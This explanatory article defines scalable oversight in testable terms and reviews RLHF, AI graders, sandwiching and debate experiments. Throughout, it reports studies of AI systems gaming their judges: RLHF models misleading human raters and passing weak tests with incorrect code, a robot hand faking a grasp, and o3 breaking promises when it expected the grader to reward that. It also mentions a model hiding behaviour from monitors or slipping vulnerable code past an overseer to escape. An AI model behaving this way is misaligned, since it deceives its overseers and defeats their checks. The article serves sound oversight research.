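# Scalable oversight and related AI safety terms: what they mean in testable terms and how to check that a lab does what it says

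## What makes a claim about AI safety testable?

Scalable oversight is supervision meant to stay reliable when an AI system does more, or knows more, than its supervisors can check unaided. Researchers define the term in several competing ways. Labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, describe their safety work with this term and others such as "tight feedback loop" and "human in the loop". How much regulators, customers and other researchers should trust these descriptions depends on whether anyone could check them and find them false.

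A claim about AI safety is testable if some observation could contradict it. The invented claim "We use scalable oversight and tight feedback loops to keep our models under human control" fails this test because it doesn't specify how much oversight there is, how fast the feedback loop runs or what would count as losing control. If one of the lab's models deleted a customer's database, the lab could reply that its feedback loop worked, because engineers heard about the deletion and changed the model, and that people kept control, because they could have switched the model off. If a year passed without an accident, the lab could credit its oversight. If a former employee revealed that two people read forty conversations a week, the lab could answer that this is oversight, and that it scales because a program picks the forty.

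OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes a focus on "scalable oversight mechanisms that evolve alongside the increasing capabilities of AI systems" and lists human control among the company's core principles. It also mentions earlier work in which AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws, and admits that the company's hope of using AI to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is "not yet proven". It is a statement of principles, so it would be unfair to read it as a test report, but it doesn't specify a result that would show the oversight mechanisms failing.

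### How a model learns to please its judge

A language model starts as a program that predicts the next word of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing, after which it can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions. They then adjust it in a stage called post-training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, sorts post-training into three kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, a learned judge rates the model's answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores them, for instance by running a test on code that the model wrote. In reinforcement learning generally, the model tries many answers, each answer earns a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's internal settings to make high-scoring answers more likely.

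The best-known version of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into these steps:

1. People look at samples of the model's output and give feedback, often by picking the better of two conversations.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those verdicts. It turns any output into a single number.
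3. Developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the original model until its outputs score well with the reward model.

The last step is to find the settings that maximise the average of r(x) + λ, where x is an output, r(x) is the reward model's score for it, and λ is a correction, such as a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The expression has no term for whether x is true, so truth affects the result only to the extent that the people in step 1 noticed it.

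Many labs now also use an AI grader, a language model that reads an answer and scores it. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the common arrangement for open-ended tasks, in which a rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, the grader assesses each one, and a formula combines the results into one reward. The reward then depends heavily on how good the grader is. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also trains the grader itself, by reinforcement learning, before using its scores to train another model. The model being trained is increasingly an agent, which acts over many steps (running code, editing files, sending messages) instead of only returning text. Judging an agent requires assessing a long series of actions as well as the final answer.

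All these arrangements are vulnerable to the judge's mistakes, because training rewards whatever the judge scores highly. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people rated flat video images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself in the viewers' line of sight to the object, where they could not tell whether it was actually grasping it. Programs used as judges can be exploited too. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell.

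Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how far human approval can diverge from correctness. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then paid people to judge each answer within three minutes or each program within ten. They could check each verdict against ground truth, meaning the correct answer. After RLHF, approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The judges also became less accurate. With one reward model, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. On the programming task, where the reward came from passing the two simplest tests, models learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed the tests their judges wrote.

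The time limits surely made the judges easier to mislead, and the models were tiny by current standards, so we can infer little about a present-day lab from the percentages. But the mechanism applies more generally. Human approval is a proxy, a signal that is easy to collect and stands in for what we care about, and training against a proxy can make that proxy a worse guide than it was before. If a lab reports only that its raters like a new model, it hasn't yet shown that the model is right or safe.

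### Defining a concept by a procedure

The idea that a concept needs a procedure for applying it comes from physics. Percy Bridgman worked at pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts that every known pressure gauge broke down at these pressures, so he had to build new ones to measure them. Einstein's relativity also troubled him, because physicists had talked for centuries about two distant events being simultaneous without specifying how anyone would establish it.

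Bridgman (1927) argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, knowing what length means is knowing how to measure it, by laying a rod along the object and counting how many times it fits. He would call Newton's absolute time meaningless rather than false, because no one can measure it. Bridgman added that a concept has no meaning outside the range in which people can carry out its operations. So even if people can reliably spot a model's errors in school arithmetic, the claim that "people can spot its errors" may have no settled meaning for mathematics that none of them understands.

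As researchers use the term today, an operational definition names a procedure that anyone can use to decide whether a term applies, and to what degree. A good recent example is the definition of "reward-seeking", the tendency of a model to pursue its grader's approval instead of what its developers want. This tendency is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-behaved model act identically whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) therefore defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

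The test for reward-seeking follows from its definition. Researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise. A late training version of OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when trained to believe the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when trained to believe it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. If the two copies had behaved alike, the result would have counted against reward-seeking on that task.

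The standard objection to Bridgman is that a concept is not the same as the procedure used to measure it. Psychologists studying hunger in rats measured it by the hours since the last feeding. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) points out that a theorist who takes hunger to mean a bodily need for food will not accept this measure as equivalent, because it ignores how much energy the animal has spent. If the procedure were the concept's whole meaning, nobody could ask whether it was a good procedure. A lab could define "safe" as passing its own test, and any model that passed would be safe by definition.

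Bridgman also accepted the awkward consequence that a new procedure makes a new concept. Distance measured by rod and distance measured by light beam would strictly need different names, and physicists use one name only because the results agree where both methods apply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carl Hempel objected that concepts of length and temperature would then multiply without end. Bridgman later conceded that equating meaning with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

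Cronbach and Meehl proposed construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the thing its name refers to, for cases where no single measurement settles the matter. They imagine a test of proneness to anxiety. It correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how badly people think after a painful electric shock, and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. It barely correlates with social class or vocational aim, so it is unlikely to be measuring academic ambition instead. None of these measures is anxiety itself, but together they make a decent case that the test measures it.

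Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, rejected for psychology Bridgman's rule that each way of measuring something should have its own name. They asked researchers to measure each trait by at least two methods that differ as much as possible, and to show that measures of the same trait agree and don't correlate too strongly with measures of other traits. Their classic example of failure is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, generally less than they correlated with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. A safety test could fail in the same way if a score labelled "honesty" mostly tracked how capable the model was.

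Researchers now apply these ideas to AI. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that if two mathematics tests both measure mathematical skill, a model that does better than average on one should also do better than average on the other. Højmark and colleagues checked their own procedure in a similar way. They ran it on a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, which should be more reward-seeking than the ordinary version. That model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

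In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 published tests of language models and found that 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% came with evidence that they measured what they claimed to measure, known as construct validity. Schwettmann (2025) notes in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that people disagree even about what counts as sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user. Her organisation, Transluce, builds a tool that turns a loose description of a behaviour into a written rubric for deciding whether a transcript contains it. If the rubric is wrong, experts can point out where.

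### What the claim has to name

A testable safety claim specifies a system, a procedure, a quantity and a result that would count as failure. The invented claim contains none of these. A testable version, also invented, might read: "From March to May, a second AI model checked every action of our coding agent, version 4.1, before it took effect, and held anything suspicious for an engineer to approve or block. We ran 500 trials in which testers made the agent attempt a forbidden action, and would have withdrawn the agent if the checker had stopped fewer than 95% of the attempts."

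This is a much smaller claim, and someone could show it to be false. Each part has work to do:

- The system has to be a particular version, because versions differ. The two stages of o3 came from the same training run, yet the later one was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted.
- The procedure has to include who or what judges, what they see and how long they have. "Human review" by Wen and colleagues' participants meant three minutes per answer.
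- The quantity has to be close to the thing that matters. Approval and correctness are both measurable, and only one of them would have exposed the problem in that experiment. The size of the test matters too: 95% success in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 93% to 97%. Just 16.0% of the tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
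- The lab has to fix the failing result in advance. Otherwise it can present 80% as a success once it has seen the number.

A claim that names these things can still be false, or its threshold may not be sensible, and a lab would have to disclose more details than these. A 95% stopping rate is only one operational measure of "human control", which is a broad idea. Following Campbell and Fiske's advice, anyone who wants to use the broad phrase should have several different measures that agree.

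### Defined, effective, in use

Even a precise claim leaves more than one thing to check. For example, a smoke alarm manufacturer can specify that its alarm sounds within a stated time once smoke reaches a stated density. A laboratory test with real smoke can show whether the alarm works, but someone has to check the alarm in a particular house to find out whether it is switched on. An excellent alarm with no battery protects nobody. An alarm with a fresh battery and a dead sensor is arguably worse, because the family thinks it is protected. Pressing the test button sounds the horn, but on many alarms it reveals little about whether the sensor still responds to smoke.

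Safety methods at AI labs can fail in the same ways. The RLHF procedure that Wen and colleagues studied was exactly defined and certainly running, but it did not make the answers more correct. The invented coding agent could have the opposite problem if its checker stopped 97% of forbidden actions in the trials but the lab, to save money or time, ran it on only a tenth of customers' sessions. Outsiders can judge the definition by reading it, and they could repeat the trials if they had access to the checker and the agent. To find out whether the checker was running on a given customer's session in April, they would also need the lab's own records and some reason to believe them.

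## What does "scalable oversight" mean?

People use the term "scalable oversight" for different claims. A lab may mean that it needs few human ratings to train a model, that it can supervise a model that knows more than its staff do, that it gets more reliable judgements from each hour of review, or only that software monitors every session. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others, so it helps to know where each meaning came from and how to test it.

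### When checking costs too much

Papers usually trace the term to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). The paper describes a developer who can check whether an AI has done what it should, but can't practically do so often. In its example, a robot cleans offices, and the true objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result closely. Nobody will spend hours on every training example, so the developer uses signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can do well on these signals without cleaning properly.

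Amodei and colleagues proposed studying the problem through semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts at the task (episodes) but is scored on all of them. Suppose a robot cleans 1,000 offices and an inspector examines 100, chosen at random. The robot has to maximise the average reward that inspecting all 1,000 would give, while seeing the rewards for only those 100.

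The simplest approach is to learn only from the 100 inspected offices and ignore the other 900, but this is slow. The robot could learn faster by predicting the inspector's verdict and using its predictions as the reward in the offices the inspector didn't visit. It might discover that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the verdict well, and later that looking for visible dirt works nearly as well and takes even less effort. It also has to learn when these proxies fail. Once it learns that visible dirt doesn't predict the verdict when a mess is hidden under the rug, hiding a mess lowers its score even in an office that nobody inspects. In an "active" variant, the robot chooses which offices to have inspected.

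Amodei and colleagues suggested a way to test for scalable oversight in this sense. Researchers would start with a simple task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and show the agent its reward on a random 10% of episodes. An oversight method succeeds if the agent learns nearly as quickly as it would if it saw the reward every time. The researchers can score this exactly because they have the true reward for every episode.

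By this standard, ordinary RLHF is a modest form of scalable oversight, because the reward model extends people's judgements of a sample of outputs to all the others. But the 2016 definition assumes that the inspector's occasional judgements are correct, and that assumption fails when the AI knows more than the inspector.

### When the overseer knows less

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. The overseer, which can be a person, another AI or a combination, has to judge the AI's work reliably even after models reach broadly human-level performance. This includes cases where a model has important knowledge that the overseer lacks or is trying to mislead the overseer. Unlimited time might not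 help the overseer in these cases.

Bowman and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for this newer meaning, although its discussion is about scarce evaluations. Later papers, including *The Oversight Game* (2025), do the same. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) was more explicit about the change, arguing that once AI has general human-level abilities, the purpose of scalable oversight shifts from saving data and labour to keeping the AI safe. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) keeps both meanings, listing the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour as separate challenges. The difference matters when a lab presents evidence, because showing that 10% of the usual ratings are enough doesn't show that the raters can judge a model more capable than they are.

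Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes how a student whose teacher is less intelligent may learn to write answers that get high grades even when the student knows they are wrong. Let R* be the true reward and R the reward the overseer gives. If a model can predict the difference R − R*, training it on R may likewise teach it to exploit the overseer's mistakes. Collecting more ratings helps with random errors, which tend to average out, but doesn't correct a mistake that all the raters share.

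Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets an ideal for what it calls amplified oversight: the human's feedback should be as good as it would be if that human understood all the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on the decision without limit. The ideal is useful, but nobody can run the comparison because no such human exists. A practical test needs tasks that are too hard for the overseer but have answers the experimenter can get from another source.

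### Reliability for a given cost

We can also treat oversight as a matter of degree. Given enough time, a person could correctly judge many of the actions an AI takes, but there are too many to review. Suppose coding agents submit 1,000 changes a day and a careful review of each takes two hours. Reviewing them all would require 250 people working eight-hour days. If an AI assistant let each reviewer reach the same accuracy in six minutes per change, 13 people would be enough.

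On this definition, a method is an improvement if it gives more reliable judgements with the same resources, or equally reliable ones with fewer. The test is to plot accuracy against resources used, with and without the method. Those resources should include waiting time, since an agent that waits an hour for approval of every command isn't much use. This is probably the most practical definition for the near future, but it needs to be used with the knowledge-gap definition, because some errors would get past the overseer with any realistic amount of resources.

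### Watching a lot of outputs

In its loosest sense, "scalable oversight" means covering a large number of inputs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) notes this meaning, which is partly why Google DeepMind researchers adopted the term "amplified oversight" instead. In commercial software, "oversight" can mean little more than visibility. Microsoft advises companies that run many AI agents to keep a registry of them, track their performance, usage and costs, and provide "role-specific oversight", meaning dashboards for different managers. The natural test is coverage, the share of sessions or actions that the system records, though a dashboard could cover every session without anyone finding out whether the agents' answers were right.

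The volume of AI output is still a serious problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The paper argues that the quantity of AI output could overwhelm human overseers long before its difficulty does.

### Rewarding honesty and catching errors

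Under any of these definitions, "scalable oversight" can refer to a training method that makes honesty the model's best policy, or to a mechanism that catches a model in use when it says something false or does something bad. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) distinguishes the two. To test the training method, researchers need to know whether telling the truth earns the model a higher score than lying, which the paper's agent score difference measures. To test the catching mechanism, they need to count the bad outputs it stops and the good ones it blocks by mistake.

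A method can do one of these jobs well and the other badly. An hour-long debate about each answer might produce excellent training labels, but it would be too slow for approving an agent's commands. A monitor that catches bad behaviour during deployment may become less useful if developers train on its verdicts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that the AI could learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

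Researchers use similar language for both jobs. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe Google DeepMind's aim as helping weak overseers give strong AI systems good incentives during training. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that works only at deployment. A lab that uses the term therefore has to specify whether it means training or deployment.

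### The main proposals

Most of the well-known proposals depend on judging work being easier than doing it, at least with help:

- In debate, two copies of an AI argue for opposing answers and point out each other's mistakes, and a person or weaker model picks the winner. A liar faces an opponent that knows as much as it does. The method fails if lies are easier to defend than to refute.
- In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gets copies of an AI to answer them and combines the results. Developers train a new AI to imitate this whole team, then repeat the process with copies of the new AI. Errors must not build up from one round to the next.
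- In recursive reward modeling, people use RLHF to train AIs on simpler tasks, then use those AIs to help judge harder work. For example, people assessing an AI's plan for a city could get help from an AI that evaluates traffic, which they had trained with the help of another that evaluates road widths.
- In AI critique, a model points out possible flaws in an output and a person decides whether they are real. A lawyer may need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but only minutes to judge a few suspicious lines.
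- In weak-to-strong training, developers train a strong model on a weaker overseer's imperfect labels. They hope that it learns the intended task without copying the overseer's mistakes. This approach doesn't try to improve the overseer at all.

Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, gives some reason for optimism about debate. Computers can solve problems in the class P quickly. For problems in NP, they can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one seems to take far longer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* compares people demonstrating a task to P and people evaluating an AI's attempt to NP. In an idealised debate, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and probably much more. The judge follows just one line of argument through a tree of possible arguments far too large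 to read in full. But the result assumes the debaters play optimally, which real models may not do.

The proposals are also less definite than their names suggest. For example, a lab could prompt one model to argue both sides of a question and call this debate, but Bowman and colleagues regard that as an approximation because the full method trains the debaters against each other. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the proposals fuzzy, says they often lack important technical details, and doubts that most real tasks split cleanly into easier parts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modeling and the supervision of individual reasoning steps for agents in real use.

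Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading lab using such scalable oversight protocols in production. This is compatible with the widespread use of AI graders in training, which many people would also call scalable oversight.

### Four hard cases

The definitions give different answers about some common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Costly checking | Knowledge gap | Reliability for cost | High volume |
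|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI grader, weaker than the model, reads every output | Yes, if occasional expert checks guide it | Only if it stays accurate on work beyond its own ability | Only if it beats other uses of the same budget | Yes |
| Experts check 1% of outputs | Yes, if their verdicts guide training on the rest | No, if the model knows more than they do | Depends on how rare the errors are | No |
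| Unit tests check code | Yes, if occasional full reviews back them up | Only for behaviour that the tests cover | Usually | Yes |
| A program checks formal proofs | No, because checking is already cheap | Yes, for the statement as written | Yes | Yes |

The AI grader is the most contentious case, because people can easily assume that an AI that reads everything also judges it well. Jain and colleagues built an AI rater that searched the web to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, however, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing them evidence the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. This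 is good evidence that a limited amount of human work can make oversight more reliable, but it isn't evidence about superhuman models, because high-quality human raters could supply the correct answers.

Even when AI reviews all the evidence, its findings can remain in serious doubt if there are no correct answers to check them against. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) describe how METR, an independent research group, investigated a hack carried out by a swarm of AI agents. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts, and still doubted whether its AI tools were reliable.

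Experts who check a random 1% of outputs may judge those outputs very well, and their sample can give a good estimate of how often the model makes common errors. But they have only a 1% chance of seeing any particular harmful action. If the model takes k harmful actions, the chance that they see at least one is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which is about 63% for 100 actions and reaches 95% only at about 300. This rate of checking may be acceptable for spelling mistakes, but it is far too low for an action that does serious damage the first time.

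A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and checks the output. The tester doesn't have to be cleverer than the code's author, so in a narrow sense the method scales beyond human ability. But it misses errors on inputs that nobody thought to test, as with the incorrect programs that passed the judges' tests in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

A proof checker is stricter because it verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules. Even a far more intelligent author can't get an invalid step past a correctly built checker. People still have to decide whether the formal statement expresses what they wanted. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar division of work for software, in which people approve the relatively few decisions and requirements, and machines check every change against them. This is a sensible plan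 where someone can write the requirements down precisely, but nobody has a formal specification of honest advice, for example.

Some researchers would exclude automatic checks from scalable oversight because a developer can use a check's result directly as a reward. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) similarly separates problems whose solutions a benchmark can score from "hard-to-supervise" ones that depend on fallible human judgement. It places research on scalable oversight among the hard-to-supervise problems.

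### A working definition

A testable definition has to include both the knowledge gap between the AI and the overseer and the resources needed to close it. For a given kind of task, an oversight method is scalable over a stated range of gaps if a named overseer using it, within a stated budget per output, keeps the error rate at or below a stated limit throughout that range. In symbols, e(g, b) ≤ ε for every gap g in the range, where e is the error rate, b is the budget and ε is the limit.

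The overseer includes every person and program that contributes to the verdict. The gap is what the AI knows or does that the overseer couldn't check unaided. A lab might measure it as a difference in accuracy on the same questions, or as the number of outputs per hour of reviewers' time. The budget covers computing and delay as well as human labour. For instance, Jain and colleagues' AI rater ran 50 times on each sentence.

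The error rate should be split into the share of bad outputs that the overseer accepts and the share of good outputs that it rejects. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, an overseer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time but catches none of the harmful actions. Measuring either share requires knowing which outputs are actually good or bad, which becomes harder as the gap between the model and the overseer grows. Bowman and colleagues address this with sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts score the result.

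## How can oversight be tested on tasks the overseer cannot judge?

Sandwiching takes its name from the model's position between the non-experts and the experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, using medical advice as an example. A large language model has memorised more medical research than any doctor, along with plenty of outdated studies and bad advice from social media. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training could get it to give only sound advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature.

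An experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. Researchers choose a task that the experts do well and the non-experts do badly. The model should have most of the knowledge it needs but fail to use it reliably when someone simply asks.
2. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model. They can question it, retrain it or set copies of it against each other, but they can't use any help from the experts, including anything the experts wrote beforehand. They keep adjusting their approach until they are convinced that the model does the task well. This is the inner loop.
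3. The experts score the result by comparing it with what the model does under their own careful supervision.
4. The researchers revise the oversight method and run the inner loop again. This outer loop ends with a verdict on whether any method of that type is good enough and, if not, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do.

The aim is to find a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because nobody could run the outer loop on a model that knows more than every expert. A good score on the first attempt at a new task is therefore stronger evidence than a good score on the tenth attempt at a familiar one.

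### The first trial

Bowman and colleagues published the first trial of sandwiching in November 2022. They simplified the design by letting participants only chat with the model, not retrain it, and by using an answer key instead of experts. One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions that often need specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, which asks questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read the whole story. The model had 52 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it.

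| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best condition | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model scored highest when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a reward model picked the best attempt. People working with the model still beat that score by about ten percentage points on both tasks. Some of them asked about each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time to see whether the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked it to quote the relevant passage, which they could look up.

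The result was encouraging, but the trial was small and made the overseers' job easier than it would be in practice. Each task had five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each group because that person's unaided score (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories) was far above everyone else's and above the model's. This was reasonable, since sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but it also made it harder to notice when the model's help was useless.

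The researchers also revealed the correct answer after each question. Participants probably didn't learn much from these answers, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. But seeing the answers meant they didn't have to do the hardest part of the job, deciding without an answer key whether a strategy is reliable enough to use.

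Participants were sometimes confidently wrong, too. When Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers to the exam questions, weighting each by the person's stated confidence, the combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% in 84 cases but was right in only 81% of them. They concluded that the method wasn't good enough for high-stakes use.

Most of the work that people now give to AI is also very different from answering multiple-choice questions. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to software requirements. A user who can't fully specify or check a program describes what they want, and the model writes a requirements document. The researchers score how well the document reflects what the user meant, and they judge the oversight method by the gap between the scores under non-expert and expert supervision.

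### Deferring to the model

The participants in the 2022 trial could have beaten the model without being good at catching its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model about an exam question were less likely to get it right. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking to the model did any harm. But it is consistent with people answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that stops helping once the model knows everything its overseer knows.

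Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each person answered four questions, and the model's initial answers were right for exactly three of them. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time. They scored 55% before talking to it and 71% afterwards. This improvement doesn't show that oversight succeeded, because anyone who had copied the model's initial answer every time would have scored 75%.

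Half of the participants also read arguments from the model for both answers before chatting with it. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so that result needs repeating.

In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers, who read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers averaged 74%, or 73% if they also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written for checking its answer. Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

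After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some had been promised $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. The same could easily happen at a lab, where an employee checking whether a powerful model is safe probably already knows how the model would answer that question, and may have seen it answer almost every other question correctly.

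An oversight experiment should therefore compare its overseers with someone who always agrees with the model, and should report separately how the overseers did when the model was wrong. Comparing them only with unaided people isn't enough, because in the first experiment that would have shown a gain of 16 percentage points even though the overseers did worse than if they had always agreed with the model.

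### Why judge accuracy can mislead

All these experiments measure judge accuracy, which is how often the overseer reaches the correct answer under a given oversight method. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues show the flaw in this measure with a hypothetical method called OpenTrust, in which the model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time when they let it pick which answer to argue for on a sample of school mathematics problems. A judge using OpenTrust would therefore have been right equally often without doing any oversight. If the model started to lie, the judge's accuracy would collapse, and no one could have predicted that from the earlier score.

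Their alternative is the agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much the model gains by arguing for the truth. Researchers run the oversight method twice on the same question. In one run the model argues for the true answer and in the other it argues for the false answer, and each time the judge states how probable the model's answer is. Then:

ASD = log p(true answer, when argued for) − log p(false answer, when argued for)

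Suppose the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the model argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when the model argues for that one. These probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. With natural logarithms, the ASD is −0.22 − (−0.51), or about 0.29. This judge favours whichever answer the model argues for, so it would usually accept a false one, but the model still scores slightly higher when it argues for the true answer. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is zero.

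When two copies of the same model debate and present their arguments simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript whichever side we are scoring, so the probabilities it gives the two answers must add up to 1. If the judge gives 0.8 to the true answer, the false one gets 0.2, and the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39. For this kind of debate, judge accuracy and ASD measure much the same thing. They diverge for methods in which the judge hears only one side.

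Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions, with plausible wrong answers that a model had written. The judge was GPT-4o mini. The models that argued were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. For the results, the researchers used a version of ASD that replaces logarithms with squared errors and has a maximum of 2:

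- Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on the number of turns and on whether the debaters took turns or argued simultaneously.
- A judge who answered without hearing from any other model scored 1.24.
- A judge who read a single argument for one answer scored 1.23. This was meant to imitate RLHF.
- Consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it, scored between 0.28 and 0.37.

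The most striking result is that the judge in consultancy became easier to manipulate when it could ask questions, which we might expect to help it expose a liar. The judge did best with debate, but only slightly better than when it heard nothing, and it was already quite good at these problems without help. The experiment is therefore a useful demonstration of the measure, but it provides little evidence about tasks far beyond the judge's ability.

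An average ASD can also hide rare failures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that a model might need to get only one piece of vulnerable code past its overseer to copy itself out of the lab's control. They suggest that researchers also look at the questions with the worst ASD.

### What later debate experiments changed

Most debate experiments before 2025 measured judge accuracy, and their results varied with what the judge could see. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises them. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates didn't help people answer reading questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read the source text and the judge couldn't, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with weaker AI judges. Kenton and colleagues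 (2024) found that when no text was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

The successes are hard to interpret for two reasons. When only the debaters can read the text, debate may help mainly because they quote it to the judge, rather than because they expose lies. Consultancy was also an easy method to beat, because the experimenters usually made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the judge often heard only the wrong side, while a debate judge always heard both.

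Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) avoided both problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their debates, one model proposes its own answer to a problem, and a critic then agrees or disagrees with it. The judge, a weaker model, sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends the same answer without a critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and scored the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

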